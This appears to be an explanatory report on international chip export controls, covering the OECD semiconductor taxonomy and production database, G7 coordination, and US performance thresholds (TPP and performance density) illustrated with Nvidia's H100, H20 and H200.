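# OECD and G7 work on common definitions and thresholds for controlled semiconductors

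## Chip export controls and the roles of the OECD and the G7

An export control is a law that requires government permission before certain goods, software or technology leave the country. Since 2018 the United States has used such laws to limit China's access to advanced semiconductors, including the chips used to train and run AI systems. Japan, the Netherlands and other allies have tightened their own controls. Each government writes its own definition of a restricted chip, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Group of Seven (G7) look like natural places to agree on a shared one. The OECD, based in Paris, does economic research and develops policy guidelines for its member countries, most of them wealthy democracies. The G7 brings together the leaders and ministers of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States,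 and the European Union also takes part.

As of early December 2026, neither the OECD nor the G7 has published a common definition of controlled chips or a common threshold, meaning a numerical value above which a chip needs an export licence. The OECD has a statistical classification of chips and a forum where officials exchange information. The G7 has issued statements and has a group of officials who work on semiconductors. The definitions that bind exporters are in national and EU law.

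The newest documents leave this unchanged. In the G7 Trade Ministers' Communiqué (2026), issued in Paris on 6 May, the ministers promised further exchanges about weak points in strategic sectors, partly with the aim of "addressing the risk of technology leakage". The G7 leaders used the same words in their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), issued at Évian on 17 June. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted 21 commitments in that statement, none of which mentions chips. In November, the G7 foreign ministers' joint declaration (2026) condemned China for supplying Russia with dual-use components, a category that can include chips, but did not specify the components. The OECD's *How economic security is shaping science, technology and industrial policy* (2026), published in September, covers semiconductors, but it is an analysis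 and contains no commitments.

The San Francisco Declaration, a joint text on AI hardware, appeared in November from outside the OECD and the G7. Ten countries signed it, including Japan, the United States and Britain, and the US State Department released it. According to Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026), the declaration aims to strengthen the protection of sensitive technologies and infrastructure behind AI supply chains.

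### How an export control works

Export control starts with a control list, a legal document that uses technical parameters to define which items need a licence. Many of these items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A 2021 EU regulation requires authorisation for exports of dual-use items, and the European Union's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) updates the common list that applies in every member state. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, maintains the equivalent list, the Commerce Control List.

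Viski (2023) traces a shift in the meaning of "dual-use" to 2018. Until then, modern trade controls focused on whether an item had a concrete, identifiable military end-use. That year the US Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which ties national security to the country's "leadership in the science, technology, engineering, and manufacturing sectors". This shift makes a shared definition harder to reach. Two allies can agree from the same evidence that a chip helps to design weapons, but they have much less reason to agree on a threshold that protects the technological lead of one of them.

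Once the list exists, an exporter has to classify its product by comparing the chip's specifications with the entries on the list. It can usually ask the authority for a ruling, but it remains responsible for the classification. The result depends heavily on the exact wording of an entry. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026) gives several examples of firms keeping chips just below the limits. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded to American limits by making chips for China that fell just below them. In 2023, BIS responded by also taking account of a chip's total processing performance (a measure of computing speed) and its performance density (that speed relative to chip area). The Chinese memory maker Changxin Memory Technologies reportedly recalculated the features of its chips so that they fell below the October 2022 limits.

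If an entry does cover the product, the exporter applies for a licence, which the authority can grant or refuse, so listing a product does not ban its export. The authority starts from a presumption of refusal for some destinations and of approval for others, and weighs the remaining applications case by case. It can also waive individual applications. Under the American "validated end-user" programme, BIS approves certain facilities in advance to receive listed items without a separate licence for each shipment.

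The last step is enforcement. Customs officers can stop a shipment that lacks a licence, but they work mainly from declarations, whose codes classify goods for tariffs and trade statistics and do not give a chip's speed. Much of the enforcement that becomes public is carried out years later by investigators. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, settled with BIS for $252 million, the legal maximum. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company had made 56 unlawful shipments through a South Korean subsidiary to SMIC, China's leading chip foundry. The equipment was worth about $126 million.

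The controls described so far are all list-based. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) distinguishes these from controls on end-users (named buyers), end-uses (what the buyer will do with the item) and services. The American Entity List, which names companies such as Huawei, is an end-user control. A common chip threshold would align list-based controls but not the other three types.

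### One chip in four kinds of document

Statistical classifications, control list entries, licensing policies and political statements can all cover the same chip and are easy to confuse. All four cover Nvidia's H200, a processor for AI data centres.

The OECD's *Chips, nodes and wafers* (2024) divides semiconductors into logic, memory, analog and "others", with finer categories below these, so that governments can collect and share data in the same terms. At the level of the four broad groups, Nvidia's H200 is a "logic" chip, as are the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia adapted to American export rules, and the processor in an ordinary laptop. This grouping is adequate for counting production, but it does not separate chips that need an export licence from chips that do not, and it places no legal duty on exporters. *Speaking the same chip language* (2024), which the OECD published to promote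 the taxonomy, gives its purpose as transparency and a more resilient supply chain, and does not announce a common control list.

The relevant entry for the H200 on the Commerce Control List is 3A090. The entry sets technical limits, so it need not name the H200, and an exporter who ships a chip above those limits to China without a licence commits an offence. BIS revises the text as technology changes. In December 2024, it amended 3A090 and several related entries (BIS, 2024).

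Licensing policy determines how BIS handles an application, and the policy for the H200 changed in January 2026. Until then, BIS presumed it would deny applications to export chips of this class to China. It then moved to case-by-case review for the H200 and its equivalents. According to the Congressional Research Service, the reported conditions include testing by an independent laboratory in the United States and a cap that limits China to half of all such chips that Nvidia produces. The US government also takes 25% of the revenue. By May 2026 BIS had reportedly approved sales to ten Chinese firms. A comparison of control lists alone would not show this change, because the H200 needed a licence both before and after January.

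The G7's phrase about "technology leakage" is a political statement, presumably made with chips like the H200 in mind. It sets no rule that a licensing officer could use to decide an application or that an exporter could violate. It expresses the ministers' shared concern and may make binding national rules easier to adopt.

### What each body can do

The OECD's 1960 founding convention allows member countries to adopt decisions, which bind them, and recommendations, which do not. Both require the members' mutual agreement. On paper, the OECD could therefore adopt a binding text on chip definitions, but its actual work on chips has focused on supply and information sharing. In 2023 it convened the Semiconductor Informal Exchange Network, in which member countries and invited economies share information on markets and policies. The OECD's explanation for the network cites recent chip shortages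 and the public support programmes that followed, but not export controls. The OECD's *Mapping the semiconductor value chain* similarly advises countries to diversify supply and share information on market and policy developments.

The OECD is strong on data. In June 2026 it released figures from a new database of industrial subsidies, which tracks 525 of the world's largest manufacturing groups across 15 sectors from 2005 to 2024 (Hsiao 2026, *OECD data show China-based semiconductor makers receive outsized industrial support*). It also keeps an inventory of export restrictions on industrial raw materials, and the OECD's *Economic security in a changing world* cites this inventory as an example of the organisation's contribution. The inventory is evidence that the OECD can record in one place how different governments restrict exports, at least when the goods are less sensitive than AI chips.

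The G7 has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat. Its presidency passes to a different member each year (France held it in 2026), and the presiding government organises the meetings and largely sets the agenda. The meetings result in statements or working groups. The G7 set up its Semiconductors Points of Contact Group in 2024, under Italy's presidency, and in May 2026 G7 digital ministers welcomed the continuation of the group's work. The G7 often turns to the OECD for analysis. At a meeting in Montréal, the G7 industry, digital and technology ministers (2025) welcomed the OECD as their "knowledge partner".

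A small, loose body like the G7 can move quickly if its members want the same thing. *Economic Security and Supply-Chain Resilience* (2026), a paper from the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, argues that the G7 should be a "strategic coordination layer" above the many national and bilateral efforts. Members would first pool their intelligence on supply chains. If that proved useful, it could over time support more closely aligned export controls. The paper concedes that the move from initiatives to operational coordination is "still limited", and that the United States is pursuing its own agenda through several parallel channels.

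Governments normally agree on common control lists in the Wassenaar Arrangement rather than in the OECD or the G7. The arrangement is an informal group of states, founded in 1996, that deals with conventional arms and related dual-use items and decides by consensus. Its lists have no legal force until members write them into their own law, but many do, and the EU bases its common list on them. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, report that Russia, a member, has been vetoing new entries. Members have still used the meetings to discuss semiconductor controls, which some of them and the EU then adopted on their own. Bromley and Maletta add that the controls agreed in Wassenaar and its sister regimes are not aimed at any particular country, whereas American chip controls since 2018 have mainly targeted China.

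Membership is also a problem, because even if the G7 countries agreed fully, several other governments would need to adopt the same rules. Taiwan, where TSMC fabricates the H200, belongs to neither the OECD, the G7, nor Wassenaar. The Netherlands, home of the equipment maker ASML, is in the OECD and Wassenaar but takes part in the G7 only through the EU. South Korea, a major producer of memory chips, attends the G7 as a guest.

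### Why a common definition matters

Rogowsky (2026), in *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge*, argues that unless allies adopt similar controls, Chinese firms can turn to European or Asian suppliers, and proposes an alliance with common lists and shared licence data. The argument is strongest for chipmaking equipment, where Dutch and Japanese companies are leading suppliers. It applies less directly to the most advanced AI chips, because the leading designs are American and buyers who are refused them tend to go through a third country. In July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, alleged that the Chinese AI company Moonshot had used servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips in Thailand. A shared G7 definition would not by itself have prevented such use. Thailand would also have had to apply the definition, or the United States would have had to require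 a licence for the shipment to Thailand.

Separate national lists also burden exporters, because a company that ships from several countries has to classify the same chip under each country's list. Under the American conditions, an H200 bound for China first travels from Taiwan to the United States for testing, so it leaves two jurisdictions. The United States also claims authority over some chips made abroad with American technology, so a single shipment can fall under two sets of rules at once. The second classification is mostly paperwork when the parameters match, but when they differ, a chip can need a licence under only one of the two laws.

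The United States could also seek uniform rules by applying its own to allied companies. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would do this for chipmaking equipment. Several EU governments objected to the bill at a meeting on 30 November 2026. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that draws on Politico.

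Even if governments agreed on a definition, each could still decide which export license applications to approve. Two countries could adopt identical control list entries, and one could refuse all H200 exports to China while the other approved thousands of the chips.

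## Classifying chips and factories: the OECD taxonomy and database

The OECD's 2024 taxonomy comes closer to a shared definition of chips than anything else the OECD or G7 has published. It came out of the Semiconductor Informal Exchange Network, whose members mainly wanted to understand shortages, which shaped what the taxonomy covers.

### The Semiconductor Informal Exchange Network

The Semiconductor Informal Exchange Network began in mid-2023. The OECD Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, arranges its meetings and contributes to the work between them. About 25 economies sent more than 100 officials to a meeting in Mexico City in February 2024, according to the U.S. State Department's *Fourth Meeting of the Semiconductor Informal Exchange Network* (2024). When the network met in Italy that June, 51 economies and the European Union took part. The OECD's own count from that November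 is lower, at 38 economies, and it is unclear why.

Taiwan took part in the Italian meeting, so the network includes a crucial chip producer that is outside both the OECD and the G7. China was not on the list of participants, and neither were Singapore and Malaysia, which both have substantial chip industries.

The network has three workstreams, none of which deals with export controls as such. The first maps dependencies and bottlenecks, which requires comparable data on production capacity. The second catalogues the policies governments use to support their chip industries. The third prepares officials for disruptions through scenarios and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

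*Mapping the semiconductor value chain*, which the OECD published in June 2025, identifies the companies, inputs and available datasets in each segment of the industry. It finds that a few regions supply many of the critical inputs, that economies specialise in particular segments, and that trade dependencies are growing. A government that wants to restrict exports would use these findings to see where it has leverage, because a control works best when the buyer has no other supplier. The OECD treats the same bottlenecks as a risk and wants governments to reduce them.

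The US State Department has provided much of the network's funding through its International Technology Security and Innovation Fund, which Congress created in the CHIPS Act of 2022. According to the trade magazine Silicon Semiconductor, the fund receives $100 million a year for five years, starting in fiscal 2023, and also supports secure telecommunications. The department also paid for related country studies, including the OECD's *Promoting the Development of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in Panama* and a 2026 study of Costa Rica by Nieves and Silva. At the June 2024 meeting in Italy, a State Department official announced that the United States intended to fund the network through December 2025 if funds were available.

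The network continued past that date, holding its tenth meeting in Costa Rica on 21 and 22 April 2026, according to *OECD Semiconductor Informal Exchange Network in Costa Rica* (2026), an account by an invited speaker on open-source chip design. Neither the OECD nor the State Department appears to have announced whether American funding continued, but it could have, since the fund's five years run into 2027. The department's newer money is going elsewhere. In March 2026 it announced plans for a $250 million Pax Silica Fund to support minerals, infrastructure and manufacturing, according to Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*.

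Meetings have also become less frequent. The network met seven times in roughly its first fifteen months and three times in the next nineteen. The dates of the eighth and ninth meetings are uncertain. In September 2024, the U.S. State Department (2024) said the eighth would take place in Panama City in December 2025. It may have meant December 2024, since the meetings were then quarterly.

### What the taxonomy records

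The OECD published the taxonomy, *Chips, nodes and wafers*, in August 2024. One part classifies chips and the other classifies the factories that make them, known as fabs. Both help answer questions about substitution, such as whether a carmaker that cannot get a particular chip can use a different one, or whether, if a fab shuts down, another can make the same chip without replacing much of its equipment.

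The taxonomy sorts chips into four product groups. Logic chips process data and include central processing units (CPUs), graphics processing units (GPUs) and the microcontrollers in cars and appliances. Memory chips store data. Analog chips handle continuous signals such as sound, radio waves and voltage. The fourth group, "Others", covers all other chips.

The factory part groups its fields into plant information, capability and capacity. Pranay Kotasthane, who writes on India's chip policy, has filled in a record for the fab that Tata Electronics is building at Dholera in western India with technology from the Taiwanese company PSMC. The table arranges Kotasthane's entries under the OECD's fields.

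| Set of fields | Field | Entry for Dholera |
|---|---|---|
| Plant information | Location | Dholera, Gujarat, India |
| | Owner | Tata Electronics, with PSMC technology |
| | Status | Under construction |
| | Start year | Late 2026 (target) |
| | Business model | Foundry |
| Capability | Chip type | Logic |
| | Detailed chip type | Microcontrollers, CPUs, systems-on-a-chip |
| | Feature size | 28nm to 110nm |
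| | Wafer size | Blank |
| | Transistor type | Planar, with high-k metal gate |
| | Process technologies | Blank |
| | Semiconductor material | Silicon |
| Capacity | Wafer starts per month | About 50,000 (target) |
| | Cleanroom size | Blank |

A foundry makes chips that other companies have designed, whereas an integrated device manufacturer makes chips it has designed itself. Feature size means the process node for logic chips. For NAND flash memory, the taxonomy instead uses the number of layers and the bits per cell, and for DRAM, the working memory in computers, it uses a dimension called the half-pitch. Transistor type matters because transistors' structure has changed as chips have shrunk. Planar transistors lie flat on the silicon. In FinFETs, which replaced them in logic chips below about 22nm, the channel that carries the current stands up like a fin. In gate-all-around transistors,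 the newest design, the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel.

The taxonomy can also describe a fab to which nodes hardly apply. Kotasthane's other example is SiCSem, a plant under construction in eastern India that will make power devices from silicon carbide. The feature-size field in its entry lists no node, and the material field is much more informative.

### Why the OECD kept the categories broad

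Six principles guided the OECD's design. Trust means building on co-operation between governments and industry, and respecting the limits on sharing detailed company data. Availability means including only items for which data already exist, and using existing data collections where possible. Comparability applies between countries and over time. Tractability means simplifying a very complicated industry, even if this hides some differences between products. Adaptability means the taxonomy should keep up with new technology without constant revision. Granularity means giving as much detail as the available data allow.

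These principles conflict, so the OECD had to decide which to prioritise. At the network's second meeting, in September 2023, participants stressed that policymakers needed to draw useful conclusions from the data. The OECD therefore concluded that availability and tractability should come before granularity. More detail makes a database harder to use, and a fine breakdown is no use if most of its cells are empty. Detail can also reduce trust among the companies that hold the data, because they regard much of it as commercially sensitive.

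This order is reasonable for statistics, but a control list needs nearly the opposite. The OECD has to learn about more than a thousand fabs from the outside, whereas an exporter has to classify one product whose specifications it knows or can get. Data availability is therefore a much smaller problem for a control list, but a lack of detail is a serious one, because a broad category would either require licences for harmless goods or fail to cover dangerous ones.

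As an exception, the OECD suggests that granularity and adaptability might deserve more weight for critical chips that have no good substitutes. AI processors seem to qualify, and the six principles don't prevent the network from adding finer categories for them.

### Where the world makes its chips

In December 2025 the OECD published *The chip landscape*, the first study to use the Semiconductor Production Database that it built on the taxonomy. The database covers 1,433 fabs, of which 1,326 are in production, 53 are under construction and 54 are planned. Most of the data come from two commercial providers. The industry association SEMI supplied its World Fab Watch from the third quarter of 2025. TechInsights, a research company, supplied a September 2024 dataset of fabs that use 12-inch wafers and a broader one from the summer of 2023. OECD staff checked and supplemented these with company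 reports, interviews, media coverage and information from network members. The study presents a snapshot of September 2025, but parts of it rest on data that were one or two years old by then.

The OECD measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, meaning the maximum number of wafers it can process in a month. A wafer is the disc of silicon or other material on which a fab makes many chips at once. Because wafers come in several diameters, the OECD converts them to 8-inch equivalents by area, so a 12-inch wafer counts as 2.25 wafers.

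Capacity comparisons are easy to get wrong when wafer sizes differ. *The Chip Landscape* (Kotasthane, 2025), a summary that shares the OECD study's title, compares Dholera's 50,000 wafers a month with China's 4.23 million for similar chips and finds China about 85 times larger. But Dholera will use 12-inch wafers, so its capacity in the OECD's unit is about 112,500, and the ratio is closer to 38. The wafer-size field, which is blank in the record above, would have prevented this mistake.

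Five economies have 87% of the capacity now in production: China, Taiwan (which the OECD calls Chinese Taipei), South Korea, Japan and the United States. Ten companies have about half of the world total. The OECD's *The chip landscape* finds that the leaders differ by type of chip. The figures below are in millions of wafer starts per month.

| Chip type | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
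| Power and discrete | China, 6.28 | Taiwan, 2.42 | Japan, 1.60 |
| Analog | China, 3.64 | Taiwan, 2.09 | United States, 1.90 |
| Mature logic (20nm and above) | China, 4.23 | Taiwan, 2.48 | Japan, 1.24 |
| Advanced logic (below 20nm) | Taiwan, 1.55 | United States, 0.84 | China, 0.39 |
| Commodity memory | Korea, 4.58 | China, 2.37 | Japan, 2.21 |
| Specialty memory | Taiwan, 1.18 | China, 0.92 | United States, 0.67 |

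The rows cannot be added together because many fabs can make several types of chip, and the OECD counts a fab's full capacity under each type. A fab that starts 40,000 wafers a month and can make both analog chips and specialty memory adds 40,000 to each row. Double counting is much less of a problem for advanced logic, which includes AI processors, because 96% of the 48 fabs that can make advanced logic chips make nothing else. The breakdown also omits 375 fabs because the data do not show what they make.

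The figures also count each fab by its location, regardless of who owns it. Samsung's memory fabs in China, for example, count towards China's total. For this reason, anyone using the table to judge what Chinese companies can do on their own would overestimate them.

The OECD also groups fabs by node range, the most advanced of which is below 6nm. Fabs need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes, to produce chips in that range. Almost 80% of Korea's capacity lies between 6nm and 22nm, because Samsung and SK Hynix make so much memory there. American capacity is spread over many nodes. Kotasthane reads the OECD's chart as showing that China's capacity is weighted towards older nodes, particularly 22nm to 45nm and 90nm to 300nm.

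New construction will change the leading producers' shares, but it probably won't change the list of leading producers much. Kotasthane estimates that planned capacity and capacity under construction equal 81% of existing capacity in the United States, 50% in Germany, 41% in Korea and 18% in China. In advanced logic, the United States is due to add 620,000 wafer starts a month and Taiwan 470,000. In mature logic, China is due to add 810,000, three times as much as Japan and Germany together.

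Some of these plans will fail. In September 2025, the database still listed a Vedanta project in India, two years after the company's joint venture with Foxconn collapsed. In Malaysia, the chipmaker ams-OSRAM scaled back an expansion that an earlier version of the commercial data had marked as very likely to open.

The OECD thinks China's true capacity is probably higher than its estimate, because Chinese companies have little reason to publicise their capacity while other governments worry about a glut of older chips. The data providers have also sometimes recorded new Chinese investments only after the press reported them. The OECD gives no margins of error for any of its figures, because many are the providers' educated guesses and there is no underlying sample from which to calculate a margin.

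### How unreliable node labels are

Process nodes are the most familiar way to rank chip factories, but the data annex to the OECD's *The chip landscape* gives good reasons to be cautious about using them in a legal rule, even though they look precise. The annex compares the logic nodes that Samsung's foundry business advertises with those that SEMI and TechInsights record for it.

| Source | Samsung's logic nodes (nm) |
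|---|---|
| Samsung's website | 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 14, 28, 70, 90, 130, 180 |
| SEMI | 3, 8, 9, 11, 28 |
| TechInsights | 3, 5, 10, 14, 20, 28, 40, 65 |

Only 3nm and 28nm appear in all three lists. Part of the disagreement is probably because the TechInsights dataset covers only fabs that use 12-inch wafers, and companies often make their oldest chips on smaller wafers. That does not explain why SEMI lists 9nm and 11nm processes that Samsung does not advertise, or why SEMI leaves out 5nm.

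GlobalFoundries, a large American foundry, is a similar case. In 2022 the company said it offered processes at 12, 22, 28, 40, 45, 55, 90 and 130nm. SEMI's list leaves out 28, 55 and 130nm and adds 180nm and 9nm. The 9nm entry would make GlobalFoundries' most advanced process look much more advanced than any it claims to sell.

The datasets also differ on individual fabs. SEMI gives each fab a single feature size, often the smallest it can produce. TechInsights gives a range, with an estimated share of capacity for each node. The same fab can therefore appear at 40nm in one dataset and at 40, 65, 90 and 130nm in the other. If that fab divided its wafers equally among the four nodes, SEMI's method would overstate its 40nm capacity by a factor of four. Most of the errors are in this direction, so the data tend to overstate advanced capacity.

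Better record-keeping would fix only some of this, because node labels no longer correspond to physical dimensions. A smaller number used to mean that the features on the chip had shrunk proportionally. According to the OECD, progress below about 14nm or 16nm has depended more on new transistor structures, and the names have been based partly on marketing. Grouping nodes into ranges hides some of the disagreement, but the data can then no longer be used to examine 28nm chips separately.

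Even a correct node label does not show what kind of chip a fab can make. Fabs adapt their processes to particular kinds of chip, so two 40nm production lines may not be interchangeable. In the OECD's example, a company looking for a second supplier of a power management chip would have little use for a 40nm line set up for radio chips. Neither SEMI nor TechInsights consistently records these differences, and the OECD concludes that node density alone is "not a meaningful metric" for comparing where capacity lies.

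### Could the taxonomy support export controls?

The taxonomy does not work as a threshold for finished chips. Its most specific label for Nvidia's H200, "GPU", also covers the H20 and the graphics card in a gaming computer. The factory record does not separate the H20 from the H200 either, since TSMC makes both with the same generation of technology. Export controls distinguish the two by how fast they compute, which the taxonomy does not record.

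Node ranges are no better for identifying controlled chips. The OECD notes that fabs use 3nm to 5nm processes for AI accelerators, phone chips and processors in consumer devices, so a control on everything below 6nm would cover many phones. It would also miss Nvidia's A100, an older AI processor that TSMC makes at 7nm and that the United States has controlled since 2022. The OECD's 20nm line between mature and advanced logic is broader still. The OECD drew that line only for its study and invited the network to suggest a better one. American law uses a different line to define advanced-node chips.

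It might seem possible to work backwards from a fab's capacity to the computing power it can produce. The calculation would be:

*computing power per month = wafers per month × chips per wafer × share of chips that work × performance per chip*

The database contains only the first of these four numbers, and the other three vary enormously. A 12-inch wafer has room for about 60 processors as large as the H200's, or more than 600 phone chips of 100 square millimetres each. By design, the unit excludes chip size and the share of chips that work. This makes it suitable for comparing very different factories, but it can't be used to estimate how many AI chips a country could make. Performance density can't be calculated from the database either, because it requires the chip's area.

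The taxonomy covers only the making of wafers, so it leaves out packaging, the stage at which a manufacturer joins finished chips together and connects them to the rest of a device. Micron's memory packaging plant at Sanand in India, which opened in February 2026, therefore has no record. Packaging can combine several modest chips into one powerful product. The H200 depends on it, because its processor sits beside stacks of memory on a shared base called an interposer. According to Kotasthane's summary of the taxonomy, the boundary between wafer making and packaging is getting harder to defend, because wafer fabs make the interposers and TSMC has moved some packaging equipment into its fabs. The OECD considers comparisons based on wafer capacity alone "increasingly inadequate".

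The case for the taxonomy is stronger for controls on chipmaking equipment. These controls often depend on what kind of factory will receive the tools, and the OECD's fields are close to what a regulator would want to know. The American definition of an advanced-node chip, for instance, refers to transistor structure and, for flash memory, the number of layers, both of which are in the taxonomy. Transistor structure is especially useful because an engineer with an electron microscope can check whether a chip has planar transistors or FinFETs, whatever node the company advertises. Allies could use these fields as a starting point for a common description of an advanced fab, but they would still have to negotiate the values and find better evidence than the commercial datasets.

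The database can also help governments judge whether a control is likely to work. Advanced logic comes from few places, so a small number of governments could restrict most of the supply if they included Taiwan. Restricting mature logic would be a much less sensible way to deprive China of chips, because China already has more of that capacity than any other country and is adding the most. The taxonomy lets officials use "mature" and "advanced" in the same sense, which makes these questions easier to discuss without requiring agreement on policy.

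The OECD could take this only so far without damaging the database. Its agreements with the data providers oblige it to publish totals for whole economies, so a licensing officer could not look up a particular fab. It also relies on companies to share information voluntarily, whereas a control agency can compel exporters to answer its questions. A company that expected to lose a licence or a supplier because of its entry would have good reason to leave the entry vague, as the OECD suspects some Chinese companies already do.

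The database may nonetheless become more relevant to export controls. The OECD says current commercial data are insufficient to answer key policy questions, and it plans to extend its work to packaging, chip demand and manufacturing equipment. The equipment data could show which tools each kind of fab depends on. Governments would use that information to prepare for shortages, but they would also need it to decide which tools to restrict.

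## Performance thresholds: how chips are measured and where countries draw the line

The OECD's taxonomy leaves out computing speed. The United States measures it with total processing performance (TPP), which an exporter can calculate from a chip's datasheet. The American limits on TPP are the obvious starting point for a common threshold.

### Total processing performance and performance density

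The formula is in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List. The full text appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

*TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation*

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do, in trillions per second. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and they take up most of a neural network's running time. The industry counts each one as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. An exporter can usually multiply the speed on the datasheet, which already includes the doubling, by the bit length. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their results.

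Bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number being multiplied. AI chips can typically do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying the operations per second by the bit length puts both on the same scale. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

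The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts only dense operations, in which the chip processes every value in a matrix, when it calculates total processing performance (TPP). Many chips can also skip some of the zeros, and their makers often advertise the resulting "sparse" speed, which is usually double the dense one. An exporter who used the sparse figure would therefore usually get double the correct TPP.

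Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a packaged chip can contain several. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors, such as FinFETs, count towards the area. A designer therefore can't lower the density by adding memory dies or cheap silicon from an older planar process.

Paragraph a of 3A090 covers the most powerful chips, those with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Paragraph b covers the band below that, which includes chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a performance density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

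Neither paragraph applies to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker did not design or market it for data centres. This exemption keeps many gaming cards out of the controls, but it depends on how a company sells its product as well as the product's performance.

In November 2026, BIS changed the list of destinations that require a licence. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule restores earlier requirements for several groups of countries, including China, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The summary lists no change to the performance limits.

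### Why BIS replaced the 2022 test

The original limits, from October 2022, combined computing speed with the speed of the links between chips. A chip needed a licence only if it reached 4,800 on an early version of TPP and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. The limits included link speed because developers train large AI models on many chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links can leave fast processors idle.

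Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It does 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then made the A800 for China, with the same computing speed but links that run at 400 gigabytes a second. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this was legal and that Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips around the link-speed parameter.

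The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that the slower links between chips were not much of an obstacle. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reported that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Later events support this. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links. DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to reduce the time that chips spent waiting for each other.

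The October 2023 rule dropped link speed as a criterion. In a press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security attributed the change to public comments, recent technology and an analysis of the old rule's effects. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, noted that the computing limit stayed at 4,800.

A TPP limit of 4,800 alone would have been easy to avoid, because a buyer could get the same computing power from a larger number of smaller chips. BIS added performance density to prevent this. If a designer cut an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is under 4,800, but its density would still match the H100's, at more than three times the limit. The designer would have to cut the H100 into ten pieces to bring each one under the 1,600 TPP minimum, and would then need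 to connect all ten.

The 2023 rule also clarified how to calculate a chip's operations per second. Companies had told BIS that there were several ways to do this, and the agency agreed that its 2022 notes were not clear enough for everyone to get the same answer. If two governments adopted a common threshold of 4,800 but counted sparse operations differently, one could require a licence for a chip that the other allowed companies to export without one.

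### Nvidia's H100, H20 and H200

The table applies the formulas to the datasheet figures for the server versions of three Nvidia chips, using dense 8-bit operations. All three have the same 814-square-millimetre processor die, but Nvidia restricts the H20's computing speed.

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
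| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 |

The H100's performance score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and dividing that by 814 gives a density of 19.4. Both figures are more than three times the paragraph a limits. The H200 has the same figures because it is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory.

The H20 narrowly falls outside both parts of paragraph b. It is dense enough for the part that starts at a TPP of 2,400, but its TPP is 32 points (1.3%) too low. The other part starts at a TPP of 1,600, which the H20 exceeds, but the chip's density of 2.9 is about 9% below the required 3.2. These margins are so small that Nvidia very likely designed the chip around the limits. If BIS counted sparse operations, the H20's TPP would double to 4,736 and paragraph b would cover it.

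The large die also helps the H20. If the die were smaller than 740 square millimetres, the same speed would bring the chip's density to 3.2 and it would need a licence. Nvidia gets under the limit by using a full-sized piece of advanced silicon to deliver 15% of the H100's computing speed. This is an expensive way to make a weak chip, so the density test raises costs for companies that design around it.

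### Memory bandwidth and the January 2026 limits

TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between the processor and its memory (last column of the table). The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's computing speed but 19% more memory bandwidth. When a chatbot generates text, the chip has to read much of the model from memory repeatedly, so bandwidth often limits its speed more than TPP does. The H20 is therefore fairly good for running large models, though poor for training them.

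In April 2025, BIS wrote to Nvidia to require a licence for the H20, rather than amending the list, even though the chip was still below the 3A090 limits. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. After the letter, a foreign government that had copied 3A090 word for word would no longer have had the same controls on the H20 as the United States.

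Memory bandwidth became a published limit in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of a chip's export to China if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the export meets further conditions on supply, security and testing. A chip above either limit still faces a presumption of denial.

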